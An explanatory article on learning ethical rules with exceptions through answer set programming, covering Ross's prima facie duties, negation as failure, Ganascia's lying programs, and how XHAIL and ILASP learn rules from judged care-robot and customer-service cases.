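# Learning ethical rules with exceptions through answer set programming

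## Rules that hold by default, and programs that can learn them

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to build programs that can choose, or at least recognise, the ethically better action. Some of these programs apply rules that a person wrote in advance, while others learn rules from cases. Each case describes a situation and an action, and includes someone's ethical verdict, such as "unethical" or "notify the doctor". These learning programs look for rules that reproduce the verdicts and also give answers for situations nobody has judged yet.

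Several of these learners express their rules in answer set programming (ASP), a way of writing knowledge as logical rules. A program called a solver then computes the solutions, called answer sets. ASP is attractive for ethics because it has a short, exact notation for default rules, which apply unless something known blocks them. Much of everyday morality seems to have this form. For example, people say that lying is wrong but can think of exceptions.

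### Duties that give way

W. D. Ross gave the classic philosophical account of duties with exceptions in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and being able to prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross thinks it plainly right to break it, because the duty to relieve distress is, in these circumstances, more of a duty than the duty to keep promises. A utilitarian would instead say that it is right because preventing the accident does more good. To show that the amount of good doesn't alone decide what is right, Ross supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while some other act would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. Hardly anyone would think the extra unit justifies breaking the promise.

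Ross calls such duties "prima facie". An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Telling the truth is a prima facie duty because people who enter a conversation implicitly undertake not to lie, so a lie breaks a sort of promise. A lie is also, prima facie, an injury to the person who hears it. But other duties can outweigh the duty not to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010) contrasts Ross with Immanuel Kant on the most famous example, in which a would-be murderer asks where your friend is. Kant held that lying is always wrong, even in this case, while Ross thought the lie permissible.

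A default rule captures only part of Ross's view of duty. He thought a duty persists even when another outweighs it, so someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and still owes the other person something to make up for it. He also denied that any principle determines which duty wins in a particular case. We have to study the situation and form an opinion. Writing the exceptions down as rules, or having a machine find them, is therefore something Ross thought could not be done in general, though it may work well enough in a narrow domain.

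The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia took the step from philosophy to logic programs. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) moves the murderer at the door to occupied France, where you are hiding a friend and the militia or the Gestapo ask where he is. Philosophers who think morality rests on general principles have trouble with the exception, while the rule is a problem for those who think it rests on particular cases. Ganascia proposes default rules with justified exceptions as a way around this disagreement, since they can keep a general ban on lying and still recommend a lie here. He offers little argument for the premise that ethical rules are defaults, presenting it as something people commonly say and noting that some philosophers reject it.

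### How to read an ASP rule

An ASP rule has a head and a body, with the symbol `:-` between them. The symbol reads as "if", commas read as "and", and a full stop ends the rule. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, a textbook draft, opens with this one:

```
large(C) :- size(C,S1), size(uk,S2), S1 > S2.
```

The rule means that a country C is large if its population, S1, is greater than S2, the population of the United Kingdom. Capital letters mark variables. A rule with no body is a fact, so `size(france,65).` records that France has 65 million inhabitants. Given such facts for France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in 2015, a solver adds only `large(france)` and `large(germany)`. A rule with no head is a constraint, which eliminates any answer set in which its body holds. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

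What makes defaults possible is the operator `not`. In its general form a rule looks like this:

a ← b₁, …, bₘ, not c₁, …, not cₙ

The rule yields a when all the b's hold and none of the c's can be derived. Logicians call this use of `not` negation as failure, because it treats a statement as false when the attempt to derive it fails. *Answer Set Programming: A Primer* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2009) gives an example in which Dilbert is a man, and a man is single if he is not a husband. The program cannot derive that Dilbert is a husband, so it concludes that he is single without needing an explicit statement that he is unmarried.

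This is a weaker notion than saying outright that something is false. For the stronger one ASP has a second operator, classical negation, written `-` or ¬. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added it because logic programs until then had no direct way to deal with incomplete information: whatever they could not derive counted as false, and there was no room for "unknown". Compare two versions of a rule about lying:

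```
wrong :- lie, not protects_life.
wrong :- lie, -protects_life.
```

Suppose all we know is that someone lied. Under the first version, the lie is wrong, because nothing shows that it protected a life. Under the second, no verdict follows until someone establishes that the lie did not protect a life. The choice of negation therefore determines whether the exception has to be proved or ruled out. With `not`, it has to be proved, so a lie that did save a life will still be classed as wrong if whoever described the case forgot to mention that fact.

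### An answer set worked out by hand

Here is a complete program:

```
lie.
wrong :- lie, not protects_life.
```

Its answer set is easy to guess, but the definition is worth going through once because everything later depends on it. The definition works by guess and check. Pick a set of statements, M, and suppose that exactly these are true. Then simplify the program in two steps:

1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some a in M.
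2. Delete all the remaining `not` expressions, leaving the rest of their rules in place.

The result, called the reduct, contains no `not`. If applying its rules to its facts until nothing new appears produces exactly M, then M is an answer set. Eiter and colleagues explain that M embodies an assumption about which negated statements are true, and that the assumption is stable if the program can rebuild M from it.

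The program mentions three statements, so there are eight possible guesses. Four of them leave out `lie`, which is a fact, and fail at once. These are the other four:

| Guess M | Reduct | What the reduct yields | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {lie, wrong} | `lie.` `wrong :- lie.` | {lie, wrong} | yes |
| {lie} | `lie.` `wrong :- lie.` | {lie, wrong} | no |
| {lie, protects_life} | `lie.` | {lie} | no |
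| {lie, wrong, protects_life} | `lie.` | {lie} | no |

The third row shows that an excuse cannot be established just by assuming it. Assuming that the lie protects a life blocks the rule, but nothing in the program supports that assumption, so it does not reappear.

Now add a line:

```
lie.
protects_life.
wrong :- lie, not protects_life.
```

For the guess {lie, protects_life}, step 1 deletes the last rule because the guess contains `protects_life`. The two remaining facts yield exactly the guessed set, so the guess passes. No other guess does, because each one either omits a fact or adds `wrong` to both facts, and in that case no remaining rule produces `wrong`. The earlier conclusion no longer follows, even though we only added to the program.

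Reasoning of this sort is non-monotonic, which means that a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. This never happens in ordinary deductive logic, where if all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, it follows that Socrates is mortal, and no further information about him will change that.

The second program no longer derives that the lie was wrong, but it does not derive that the lie was right, or even permissible. Deriving "permissible" requires a rule for it, either written by hand or learned.

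### Lying under three ethical theories

Ganascia used this notation to write three programs for the case of the friend in hiding, each based on a different ethical theory, and ran them on a solver called smodels.

In the Aristotelian program, an agent should choose the least unjust of the available actions. Ganascia first enters lying and murder as bad, without saying which is worse, and records that telling the truth leads to murder. An ASP program can have several answer sets. Half of this program's answer sets contain the decision to tell the truth, and half contain the decision to lie. To remove the ones that contain the decision to tell the truth, Ganascia has to state explicitly that a lie is better than a murder. That gives the result most people want, but the program contains no reason for the preference.

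The Kantian program drops the ranking of better and worse. If "I" adopt a maxim, everyone else may adopt it too. A person whose maxim permits lying cannot be trusted, and a constraint rules out any world without trust. Under this program, one must therefore tell the truth, and the friend dies.

The third program follows Benjamin Constant, who argued against Kant that there are many principles, some more general than others, and that one should apply the most specific one that fits. The general principle is to tell the truth. A more specific one says that you need not tell it to someone who does not deserve it. Stripped of their variables, Ganascia's rules come to this:

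```
tell_truth :- not undeserving.
tell_lie :- undeserving.
undeserving :- truth_has_worse_result_than_lie.
```

The first line is a default rule. The third is an exception clause, a separate rule that specifies when the default is blocked. A programmer could add more exception clauses without changing the default. Every answer set of this program contains the lie. Ganascia correctly points out that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend, but the third rule still compares the consequence of the truth with a lie, so the program relies on some scale of values. In the Aristotelian version, that scale is another default, which treats murder as worse than anything else unless murder is known to be better.

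A companion paper, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, argues for modeling ethical theories in ASP because doing so exposes hidden assumptions and lets a solver work out what each theory implies. The three programs show that ASP can express a rule with exceptions. But Ganascia wrote them by hand, including the exceptions, and writing programs this way becomes impractical once the domain is wider than one dilemma.

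### Learning the rule from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that outputs logical rules. Law, Russo and Broda, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe its most common setting, which has four parts. The user supplies background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. The learner returns a hypothesis H, which is a set of rules, such that

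- B and H together entail every example in E⁺, and
- B and H together entail no example in E⁻.

In practice, the user also limits the search by declaring which statements may appear in the head and body of a learned rule, a restriction called language bias. Because an ASP program can have several answer sets, "entail" can be defined in more than one way. Cautious learners require the examples to come out right in every answer set, while brave learners require them to come out right in at least one. These requirements are the same for a program with a single answer set, like the two programs about lying.

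The smallest interesting task about lying has two cases. In case c1, somebody lied. In case c2, somebody protected a life by lying.

```
lie(c1).
lie(c2).
protects_life(c2).
```

These facts are the background knowledge. Someone has judged the lie in c1 wrong and the lie in c2 not wrong, so `wrong(c1)` is the positive example and `wrong(c2)` the negative one. A hypothesis that fits both is

```
wrong(X) :- lie(X), not protects_life(X).
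```

For most of its history, ILP had to manage without `not`, because the systems of the 1990s and after mostly learned definite clauses, which are rules with no negation. A learner limited to such clauses can't find a general rule that separates these two cases. Everything recorded about c1 is also true of c2, and without `not`, extra facts can only add conclusions, so any general rule that makes the first lie wrong makes the second one wrong as well. The learner could list c1 by name as a wrong act, but that would be memorising the verdict, which doesn't help it judge the next lie.

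Law and colleagues make the same point with birds. Their background knowledge includes two birds, a sparrow and a penguin, and in their examples the sparrow flies and the penguin does not. The rule "birds fly" wrongly covers the penguin as well as the sparrow, while "birds fly unless they are known to be penguins" covers only the sparrow.

A learner without `not` could get around the difficulty by learning separate rules for sparrows, robins and gulls, if its language bias lets it mention them. Or the person describing the cases could record absences as facts, adding `protects_no_life(c1)` to the first case. This works in principle, but someone must think of every possible excuse in advance and record, for each case, that it was missing. With a default, a fact is needed only when an excuse is present. Newer systems such as XHAIL and Law and colleagues' ILASP can learn rules with `not` directly.

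### Who has applied this to ethics

ILP was used in machine ethics before ASP learning was. In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleagues used it in systems that drew on Ross's prima facie duties and scored each action on how well it satisfied them. Abeer Dyoub and Stefania Costantini at the University of L'Aquila and Francesca A. Lisi at the University of Bari have done most of the work on combining ASP with ILP in this field, and began publishing on it in 2019. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), they want a customer-service chatbot to recognise unethical answers. Company codes of conduct require honesty or empathy but don't specify what these mean in a given conversation, and no expert can write out all the intermediate rules, so they propose learning the rules from judged exchanges. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical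 Machines*, also from 2019, starts from the same problem with abstract codes. Their 2020 survey, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argues that ILP suits ethics because judged examples are scarce and because people can read and correct the learned rules.

Their chatbot starts out with very little. The 2019 paper shows one of its few hand-written rules:

```
unethical(V) :- not_correct(V), answer(V).
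```

That is, an answer is unethical if it is incorrect. Because of the underscore, `not_correct` is the name of an ordinary property that somebody has to assert, so the rule contains no negation as failure. Dyoub and colleagues justify their choice of ASP by repeating Ganascia's premise that ethical rules are defaults, yet this rule would work just as well in a language without defaults. Their experiment was preliminary and used a small set of examples that they created themselves. They left a trial in real conversations for later.

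## Turning judged cases into facts

Before a learner can search for a rule, someone has to write the cases down as facts, attach the verdicts and declare what a rule may contain. These choices determine much of what the learner will find.

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) gives an example small enough to show every step, adapted from Trevor Bench-Capon's example of moral reasoning. Hal is a robotic assistant in a care home where many residents are diabetic. One resident, Carla, tells Hal that another resident, Dave, has insulin, and asks Hal to take it from him for her. Hal has no rule about this, so it consults Robin, its human "ethical teacher". Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, because taking insulin from a diabetic would harm him.

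### Six cases about insulin

The learner receives six cases. In each, somebody has insulin at a certain time, and Robin judges the act of taking it from them.

| Person | Time | Recorded facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | `hasInsuline` | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | `hasInsuline`, `notdiabetic` | not unethical |
| p2 | 2 | `hasInsuline`, `notdiabetic` | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | `hasInsuline` | unethical |
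| p4 | 3 | `hasInsuline`, `notdiabetic` | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | `hasInsuline` | unethical |

Background knowledge lists the seven residents, the times from 0 to 9 and the one action, `takeInsulineFrom`. The language bias takes the form of mode declarations, which are templates for the parts of a rule:

```
modeh unethical($actionName,+person,+time).
modeb notdiabetic(+person,+time).
modeb not notdiabetic(+person,+time).
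```

A `modeh` line permits a predicate in the head of a rule and a `modeb` line permits one in the body. The `$` marks a place for a fixed name, here the name of the action. The `+` marks a place for a variable, and in a body that variable has to be one the rule already uses, so the person in the body must be the person in the head. From all this the learning system, XHAIL, produces one rule in three phases, which the next section follows:

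```
unethical(takeInsulineFrom,V1,V2) :-
    person(V1), time(V2), not notdiabetic(V1,V2).
```

The double negative is awkward to read. `notdiabetic`, like the chatbot's `not_correct`, is only the name of a recorded fact, so under the rule, taking insulin from someone is unethical unless the record shows that they are not diabetic.

By this point the learner had little left to find out. The body of a rule could contain only `notdiabetic`, its negation, or neither, so any set of rules amounts to one of four policies: taking insulin is always unethical, never unethical, unethical if the owner is on record as not diabetic, or unethical unless the owner is on record as not diabetic. Only the last fits Robin's verdicts, and two cases, one with each verdict, would have been enough to identify it. Robin had already done the hard part by asking about diabetes. The example shows that XHAIL can find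 the form of a rule once a teacher has pointed out the relevant fact, but not that it can find that fact itself.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

Every case records `hasInsuline`, but no mode declaration mentions it, so it cannot appear in the rule. This is harmless here, but it means the rule also applies to people who have no insulin. The program derives that taking insulin is unethical in 67 of the 70 combinations of seven residents and ten times, which are all the combinations without a `notdiabetic` fact.

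The same restriction matters more when a new kind of excuse turns up. Suppose that p5, who is diabetic, has a month's supply at time 8 and offers Carla some of it. Robin judges that taking it is not unethical, and someone records `has_spare(p5,8)`. If nobody also adds a `modeb` line for `has_spare`, no permitted rule can mention it, however many cases contain it. In the permitted vocabulary, this case is identical to that of p5 at time 4, which has the opposite verdict, so no permitted rule can get both right. The learner will either fail or, if it was designed to tolerate errors, discard one of Robin's verdicts as a mistake.

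The head of the rule has arguments for the insulin's owner and the time, but none for Carla, the person who needs it. The verdict therefore cannot depend on whether she wants a spare dose or is about to fall into a coma, unless someone redesigns the predicate or adds a fact tied only to the time, such as `emergency(+time)`.

There are two reasons not to declare every property. The first is the size of the search. Each of n properties may appear in a rule's body, appear negated or stay out, so there are 3ⁿ possible bodies. Ten properties give 59,049, and a hypothesis may combine several rules. The second reason is coincidence. If a property is ethically irrelevant and has a probability of one half of being true in each case, the chance that it or its negation matches all six verdicts is 1 in 32. With ten such properties, the chance that at least one matches is about 27%, and the learner could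 not tell it from the real reason. A narrow language bias protects against such coincidences when there are few cases, but it also builds the teacher's idea of relevance into the result.

### Which way the default points

If a new resident arrives with no health information on record, the insulin rule leads the program to conclude that taking her insulin is unethical. This cautious default depends on how a predicate is named.

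Imagine that the person preparing the cases had recorded `diabetic` in the three cases that Robin called unethical, and nothing about diabetes in the other three. The learner could then return a simpler rule:

```
unethical(takeInsulineFrom,V1,V2) :-
    person(V1), time(V2), diabetic(V1,V2).
```

It agrees with Robin on all six cases. The two rules part company only over people whose condition is unknown:

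| What the record shows | Rule with `not notdiabetic` | Rule with `diabetic` |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is not diabetic | not unethical | not unethical |
| The owner is diabetic | unethical | unethical |
| Nothing | unethical | not unethical |

Whether anyone could actually have recorded `diabetic` in those three cases depends on what Robin knew, and the published facts don't settle it. Perhaps p1, p2 and p5 were diabetic at those times. Perhaps nobody had checked, and Robin ruled against taking the insulin for that reason. In that event `diabetic` would be absent from all six cases and no rule could use it to separate them. Classical negation would keep "unknown" apart from both answers. With `diabetic` and `-diabetic` as separate facts, a programmer can write a rule for the case where neither is on record, and have the robot ask someone:

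```
ask(V1,V2) :- person(V1), time(V2),
              not diabetic(V1,V2), not -diabetic(V1,V2).
```

Dyoub and colleagues have a second example in which the default points the other way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Dave asks Hal to help him out of his room so that he can have a coffee at the bar. This time the cases record `positiveCovid`, and the learned rule comes to this:

```
unethical(goout,V1,V2) :-
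    positiveCovid(V1,V2), goout(V1,V2), person(V1), time(V2).
```

An untested resident may go out. The language bias allowed `not positiveCovid`, so the learner could have used negation, but it did not need it to fit the facts it received. As a result, in the same building, missing information counts against taking insulin but in favour of going to the bar with a possible infection. One could defend that, since confining every untested resident is also harmful. But Dyoub and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and it looks more like a side effect of how they named the predicates than a judgement about which mistake is worse.

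The facts also have dates, which raises the question of how long they last. The table has p2 down as not diabetic at time 2, with nothing recorded at time 7. Did p2 develop diabetes, or did nobody renew the entry? The program has no rule that carries a fact forward, so it treats both the same way. Dyoub and colleagues illustrate the COVID rule with a resident called Sara, who tested positive two days earlier and now wants to go to the gym. They have Hal refuse. Yet the rule needs a positive result at the very time of going out, and an old test supplies one only if somebody adds a rule like this:

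```
positiveCovid(P,T+1) :-
    positiveCovid(P,T), not recovered(P,T), time(T).
```

The rule that an infection lasts until someone records a recovery is itself a default. Unless someone records that p1 recovered between times 2 and 3, this default conflicts with the training cases, where p1 is positive at time 2 and may go out at time 3. Hal's refusal is sensible, but it does not follow from the program Hal learned.

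### Getting facts out of a conversation

In the care home, people prepared the facts by hand. The group had tried to automate this step a year earlier, in a system that monitors customer-service chats. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues describe it in *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* (2021) as a multi-agent system, a set of six programs that pass messages to one another. Two handle the customer's question and the employee's reply. The other four extract the text of the reply, translate it into ASP, evaluate it and notify the employee of the result.

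The translator is a small parser written in the logic programming language Prolog. It covers simple English sentences with a limited grammar and vocabulary. In the worked example, a customer asks about the features of ProductX, and the reply is "ProductX is environmentally friendly". The parser turns this into `environmentally_friendly(productX)`. The system already has a fact that classes this statement as a sensitive slogan, and a learned rule:

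```
unethical(V1) :- sensitiveSlogan(V1), not relevant(V1), answer(V1).
```

Nothing on record shows that the slogan is relevant, so the solver concludes that the answer is unethical, until someone adds that fact.

Here the default works against the speaker, and the parser cannot produce the fact that could clear them. Relevance is a relation between the question and the answer, and nobody in the chat will state it, so a person has to supply it. People may also disagree about it. Dyoub and colleagues treat the slogan as irrelevant, but a customer who has just asked about a product's features might want to hear that it is environmentally friendly.

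When the solver derives neither `ethical` nor `unethical`, the system starts its learning module. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021), a shorter account of the system, explains that a human expert then labels the case. The expert must also provide the background knowledge and the mode declarations. Taken literally, this procedure sends every harmless answer to the expert unless some other rule derives `ethical` for it, because an answer that breaks no rule gets neither label. The group tested the prototype on a small set of similar examples and set up a website where people could contribute real or invented scenarios. They left a better translator and automatic mode declarations for later.

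### Language models as translators

Large language models are an obvious replacement for the parser, and researchers have measured how well they do the job, though mostly on text unrelated to ethics. Automatic encoding is still needed. *Principles2Plan* (2025), which describes a system for turning ethical principles into plans, notes that machine ethics combining rules with learning typically requires "extensive manual effort to encode ethical rules or examples".

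Alviano, Grillo and colleagues (2025) measure fact extraction most directly, in *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models*. They took problems from ASP programming competitions, used templates to turn the facts into English, and had models recover the facts. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model extracted.

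| What the model received | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to produce facts | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| The format of the facts as well | 69.4% | 84.1% |
| Best version of the authors' method | 80.9% | 98.1% |

The method asks about one kind of fact at a time, and the best versions let the model answer that the text doesn't contain it. The models are old now, but the jump in scores between the first two rows is still interesting. Without a fixed vocabulary, the models invented their own predicates, which the next program couldn't use. The high scores therefore depend on a person having already decided what to record.

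Alviano and colleagues also found that results improve when the model extracts only what the text literally states and ASP rules derive the rest. On a puzzle about robots and barriers, this raised the smaller model's score from around 50% to above 90%. In the care home example, the model would extract "Dave told the nurse he has no diabetes", and a written rule would determine whether Dave's word is good enough.

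Two other projects have language models choose the vocabulary too. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) have one model propose predicates and another criticise them, for up to five rounds, before a translator turns the text into facts. They tested this on two synthetic tasks, one about which shoes suit a business occasion and the other about arrangements of coloured pieces. After training on data in which 10% of the labels were deliberately wrong, the learned rules classified new examples with an average accuracy of 82.3% to 84.8%, depending on the model. This figure does not separate translation errors from learning errors. Their solver learns only rules without negation, so it could not learn the cautious insulin rule unless a model happened to invent a predicate for "not known to be safe".

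*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what machine ethics needs because it uses ILASP, which can learn rules with `not`. A language model reads a short story and writes the facts and the material for the mode declarations. The idea in the question goes into the head of the rule, and the statements in the story supply the body. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from sentences like "Mary moved to the bathroom", the system solved 15 with perfect accuracy and no human help. It solved two more after the researchers adjusted the learning task by hand. One of the remaining three had too many possible rules for ILASP to list. In the other two, the rule requires ideas that the story never states, such as that someone who receives a gift then owns it.

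That last failure is the most worrying one in ethics. If Carla's request went through this system, the model would find Dave and the insulin in her words but no mention of diabetes, since Robin brought that up. The learner would then have nothing from which to build the exception.

Error rates vary widely with the difficulty of the text. *FOL-Proof* (2026) examined 3,000 translations into logic that language models produced for a difficult benchmark. Of these, 1,288 were malformed, and only 23.1% matched the reference. On three easier benchmarks, between 66.1% and 73.6% matched. Newer models can do much better on tidy material. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined mathematical statements that models had translated into the proof language Lean. Among the translations that Lean accepted, it found errors in 0.5% of those by GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures are lower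 bounds, because the reviewers checked only translations that an automatic judge had rejected.

Writing valid notation is easier than getting the meaning right. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports that up to 99% of its translations were grammatical, but that figure doesn't measure whether their meaning was correct. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models wrote whole programs to solve puzzles. When they had no chance to revise, syntax errors accounted for between 2% and 22% of the failures, and most of the other failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong solution or none. Gaps in the vocabulary can also cause errors. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) included goals that the available planning vocabulary could not express. The best of six models was right 96% of the time, but even it twice wrote a formal goal for such cases. A model in the care home might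 similarly record p5's spare insulin as `notdiabetic` because that is the only excuse in its vocabulary.

Work on moral and legal text is more relevant here. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Gemma-4 31B to find ethical dilemmas in a text and encode the competing duties as logical constraints. The model is prompted to make the two duties mutually exclusive where possible, so the solver may receive a contradiction where Ross would describe one duty as outweighing another. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model extracted fathers' custody outcomes from appeal court judgments. Across four runs, it found 92% to 98% of them, compared with 91% for human annotators, and 90% to 92% of what it extracted was correct. These results are encouraging, but courts state custody outcomes outright, while the facts behind an ethical exception often go unstated.

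F1 scores like these also don't reflect which facts are most important, which matters a great deal once defaults are involved. Under the insulin rule, a translator that misses a `notdiabetic` fact causes a needless refusal, while one that invents such a fact can leave a diabetic without insulin. Under the COVID rule, the dangerous error is omission. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) lists cases where models skipped part of the text and left out something necessary. If a translator missed positive tests at the same rate as the custody model missed outcomes, Hal would help between 2% and 8% of the infected residents who asked to go out.

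## Searching for a rule that fits the cases

Given the facts, verdicts and mode declarations, the learner must find a set of permitted rules that reproduces the verdicts. XHAIL, the system that learned the insulin rule, does this in three phases: abduction, deduction and induction. Oliver Ray published it in 2009. Ten years later, Dyoub and colleagues applied it to customer-service employees' answers, and their paper gives enough detail to follow each phase.

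### Five answers to a customer

The first case is the irrelevant slogan about an environmentally friendly product, which later reappeared in the chat-monitoring system. Dyoub and colleagues count it as a violation of honesty. Their other four cases are placeholders with no content.

| Answer | Sensitive slogan? | Relevant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `environmentallyFriendly` | yes | no | unethical |
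| `xxx` | yes | no | unethical |
| `yyy` | yes | no | unethical |
| `zzz` | no | yes | not unethical |
| `eee` | no | yes | not unethical |

The mode declarations permit `unethical` in the head of a rule. In the body they permit `sensitiveSlogan`, `relevant` and the negation of each.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. XHAIL uses it to find a small set of head atoms that would give the right verdict in every case if added to the background knowledge. This is easy here because the verdicts are about the same predicate that XHAIL has to learn. The set contains `unethical(environmentallyFriendly)`, `unethical(xxx)` and `unethical(yyy)`.

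In the deductive phase, XHAIL turns each of these atoms into a rule by adding every permitted condition that is true of the answer in question:

```
unethical(environmentallyFriendly) :-
    sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly),
    not relevant(environmentallyFriendly).
```

It does the same for `xxx` and `yyy`. These three rules are the kernel set, and they become identical when XHAIL replaces the names with a variable V. They are as specific as the vocabulary allows because they include everything the cases record about the unethical answers.

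Induction then prunes the kernel set. XHAIL attaches a switch to the head and to each condition, and a solver decides which switches to turn on. Slightly simplified, the program looks like this:

```
unethical(V) :- use(1,0), try(1,1,V), try(1,2,V).
try(1,1,V) :- use(1,1), sensitiveSlogan(V).
try(1,1,V) :- not use(1,1).
try(1,2,V) :- use(1,2), not relevant(V).
try(1,2,V) :- not use(1,2).
```

If `use(1,1)` is on, the answer has to be a sensitive slogan for the rule to apply. If it is off, that condition counts as satisfied and drops out of the rule. Learning has now become an ordinary ASP problem, in which the solver picks a combination of switches and checks the result against the five verdicts. XHAIL prefers combinations with few switches on. The published result has all three on, which gives the rule that the chat monitor later used:

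```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The last condition only gives the type of V.

### A shorter rule fits the same cases

The slogan rule is sensible, but the five published cases do not require it. These are the options once the head is switched on:

| Conditions kept | Answers classed as unethical | Fits the verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| none | all five | no |
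| `sensitiveSlogan(V)` | the first three | yes |
| `not relevant(V)` | the first three | yes |
| both | the first three | yes |

In every case, the answer is a sensitive slogan exactly when it is irrelevant, so either condition alone separates the verdicts. Dyoub and colleagues call the solution with three switches minimal, but two are enough. Given the facts printed in the paper, a preference for fewer literals should have led XHAIL to one of the shorter rules. Perhaps the program they ran contained something that the paper leaves out.

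Both of those rules are worse. If every sensitive slogan is unethical, an employee may not tell a customer who asks that the product is environmentally friendly, even when it is. If every irrelevant answer is unethical, a remark about the weather is a violation. Adding two cases that someone judged acceptable, a relevant slogan and a harmless irrelevant remark, would rule out both rules, and both conditions would have to stay.

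### From one rule to three

Dyoub and colleagues went on to add two situations. In one, an employee gives a client information about another client without checking that the first is authorised to have it. In the other, an employee tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials, which they consider unprofessional even if it is true. XHAIL learned a rule for each:

```
unethical(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))) :-
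    not authorized(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))),
    client(V1), client(V2).
unethical(giveinfo(V1,V2)) :-
    context(competitor(V2)), badinfo(V1), info(V1), company(V2).
```

(The paper has V2 instead of V1 in the head of the first rule, which looks like a misprint.) The confidentiality rule is a default that makes passing on the information unethical unless an authorisation is on record. The rule about competitors has no exception, so it would also make it unethical for an employee to warn a customer about a dangerous rival product.

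The running times, in seconds, come from an old dual-core laptop:

| Phase | One rule | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.987 | 0.271 |
| Abduction | 0.221 | 0.124 |
| Deduction | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| Induction | 0.055 | 8.809 |
| Reported total | 1.671 | 9.391 |

The times listed for the phases add up to less than the totals. Induction took 160 times as long for three rules as for one. Two runs are too few to show how the time scales, and Dyoub and colleagues omit the details of the larger task. Still, some increase is to be expected, because each extra condition in the kernel set doubles the number of possible combinations of switches. They warn that XHAIL, which works well on small sets of examples, scales poorly to larger ones.

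XHAIL can also miss the best rule because it chooses a small explanation before generalising. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, gives an example with two individuals, a and b. The learner should make p true of b and false of a, with a penalty for each error. Under the background knowledge, p is true of something if r is true of it or if two separate q facts are. XHAIL chooses the single atom r(b) because it is the smallest explanation of p(b). But the only rule it can then form makes r true of everything, so p is wrongly true of a. The two q facts generalise to a single rule that gets both individuals right, but XHAIL never finds this rule because those facts are a larger explanation.

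### What counts as a solution in ILASP

ILASP, which Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda developed at Imperial College London, avoids this problem by searching the permitted rules directly. An ILASP task is a triple ⟨B, S_M, E⟩:

- B is the background knowledge, an ASP program.
- S_M is the rule space, which contains every rule that the mode declarations M permit. A hypothesis H is any subset of it.
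- E contains the examples, some positive and some negative.

An example consists of inclusions, exclusions and a context C. The inclusions are statements that should be in an answer set, and the exclusions are statements that should not. Together they describe a partial answer set, since they leave all other statements open. The context is a small program that applies only to that example. B ∪ H accepts the example if B ∪ H ∪ C has at least one answer set that contains all the inclusions and none of the exclusions. A hypothesis H is a solution if B ∪ H accepts every positive example and no negative one.

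Three judgements about slogans would look like this:

```
#pos({unethical}, {}, {slogan.}).
#pos({}, {unethical}, {slogan. relevant.}).
#pos({}, {unethical}, {}).
```

The first case is an irrelevant slogan judged unethical, the second is a relevant slogan judged acceptable, and the third is an acceptable answer that is neither a slogan nor relevant. Each case has its own context, so the facts of one conversation don't affect another. All three are positive examples in ILASP's sense, including the two judged "not unethical", which list `unethical` in their exclusions. From these cases ILASP should learn `unethical :- slogan, not relevant`, as no shorter rule fits all three.

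Negative examples have a separate purpose, which matters when a program has more than one answer set. Suppose a care robot's background knowledge leaves it a choice:

```
notify :- not wait.
wait :- not notify.
```

This program has two answer sets, one in which the robot notifies the doctor and one in which it waits. With `emergency` as the context, a positive example with `notify` as its inclusion already passes, because notifying is one of the options. A negative example with `wait` as its inclusion fails as long as waiting is still an option. To satisfy it, ILASP has to learn something like the constraint `:- emergency, wait.` *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) explains that positive examples specify what must be possible and negative examples what must be impossible. Here, the positive example means that the robot may notify the doctor in an emergency, while the negative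 example means that it must.

XHAIL cannot learn this constraint because it is a brave learner. It needs only one answer set that fits all its examples, and here the background knowledge supplies one before any learning. Law and colleagues prove more generally that any brave solution containing a constraint is still a solution without it, because constraints only remove answer sets. This limitation does not affect the slogan and insulin programs, which each have a single answer set, but it would matter for an agent that has to choose between permissible actions. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for learning legal decisions, also uses brave learning. Its task has the same three components, but a single answer set has to agree with all the examples.

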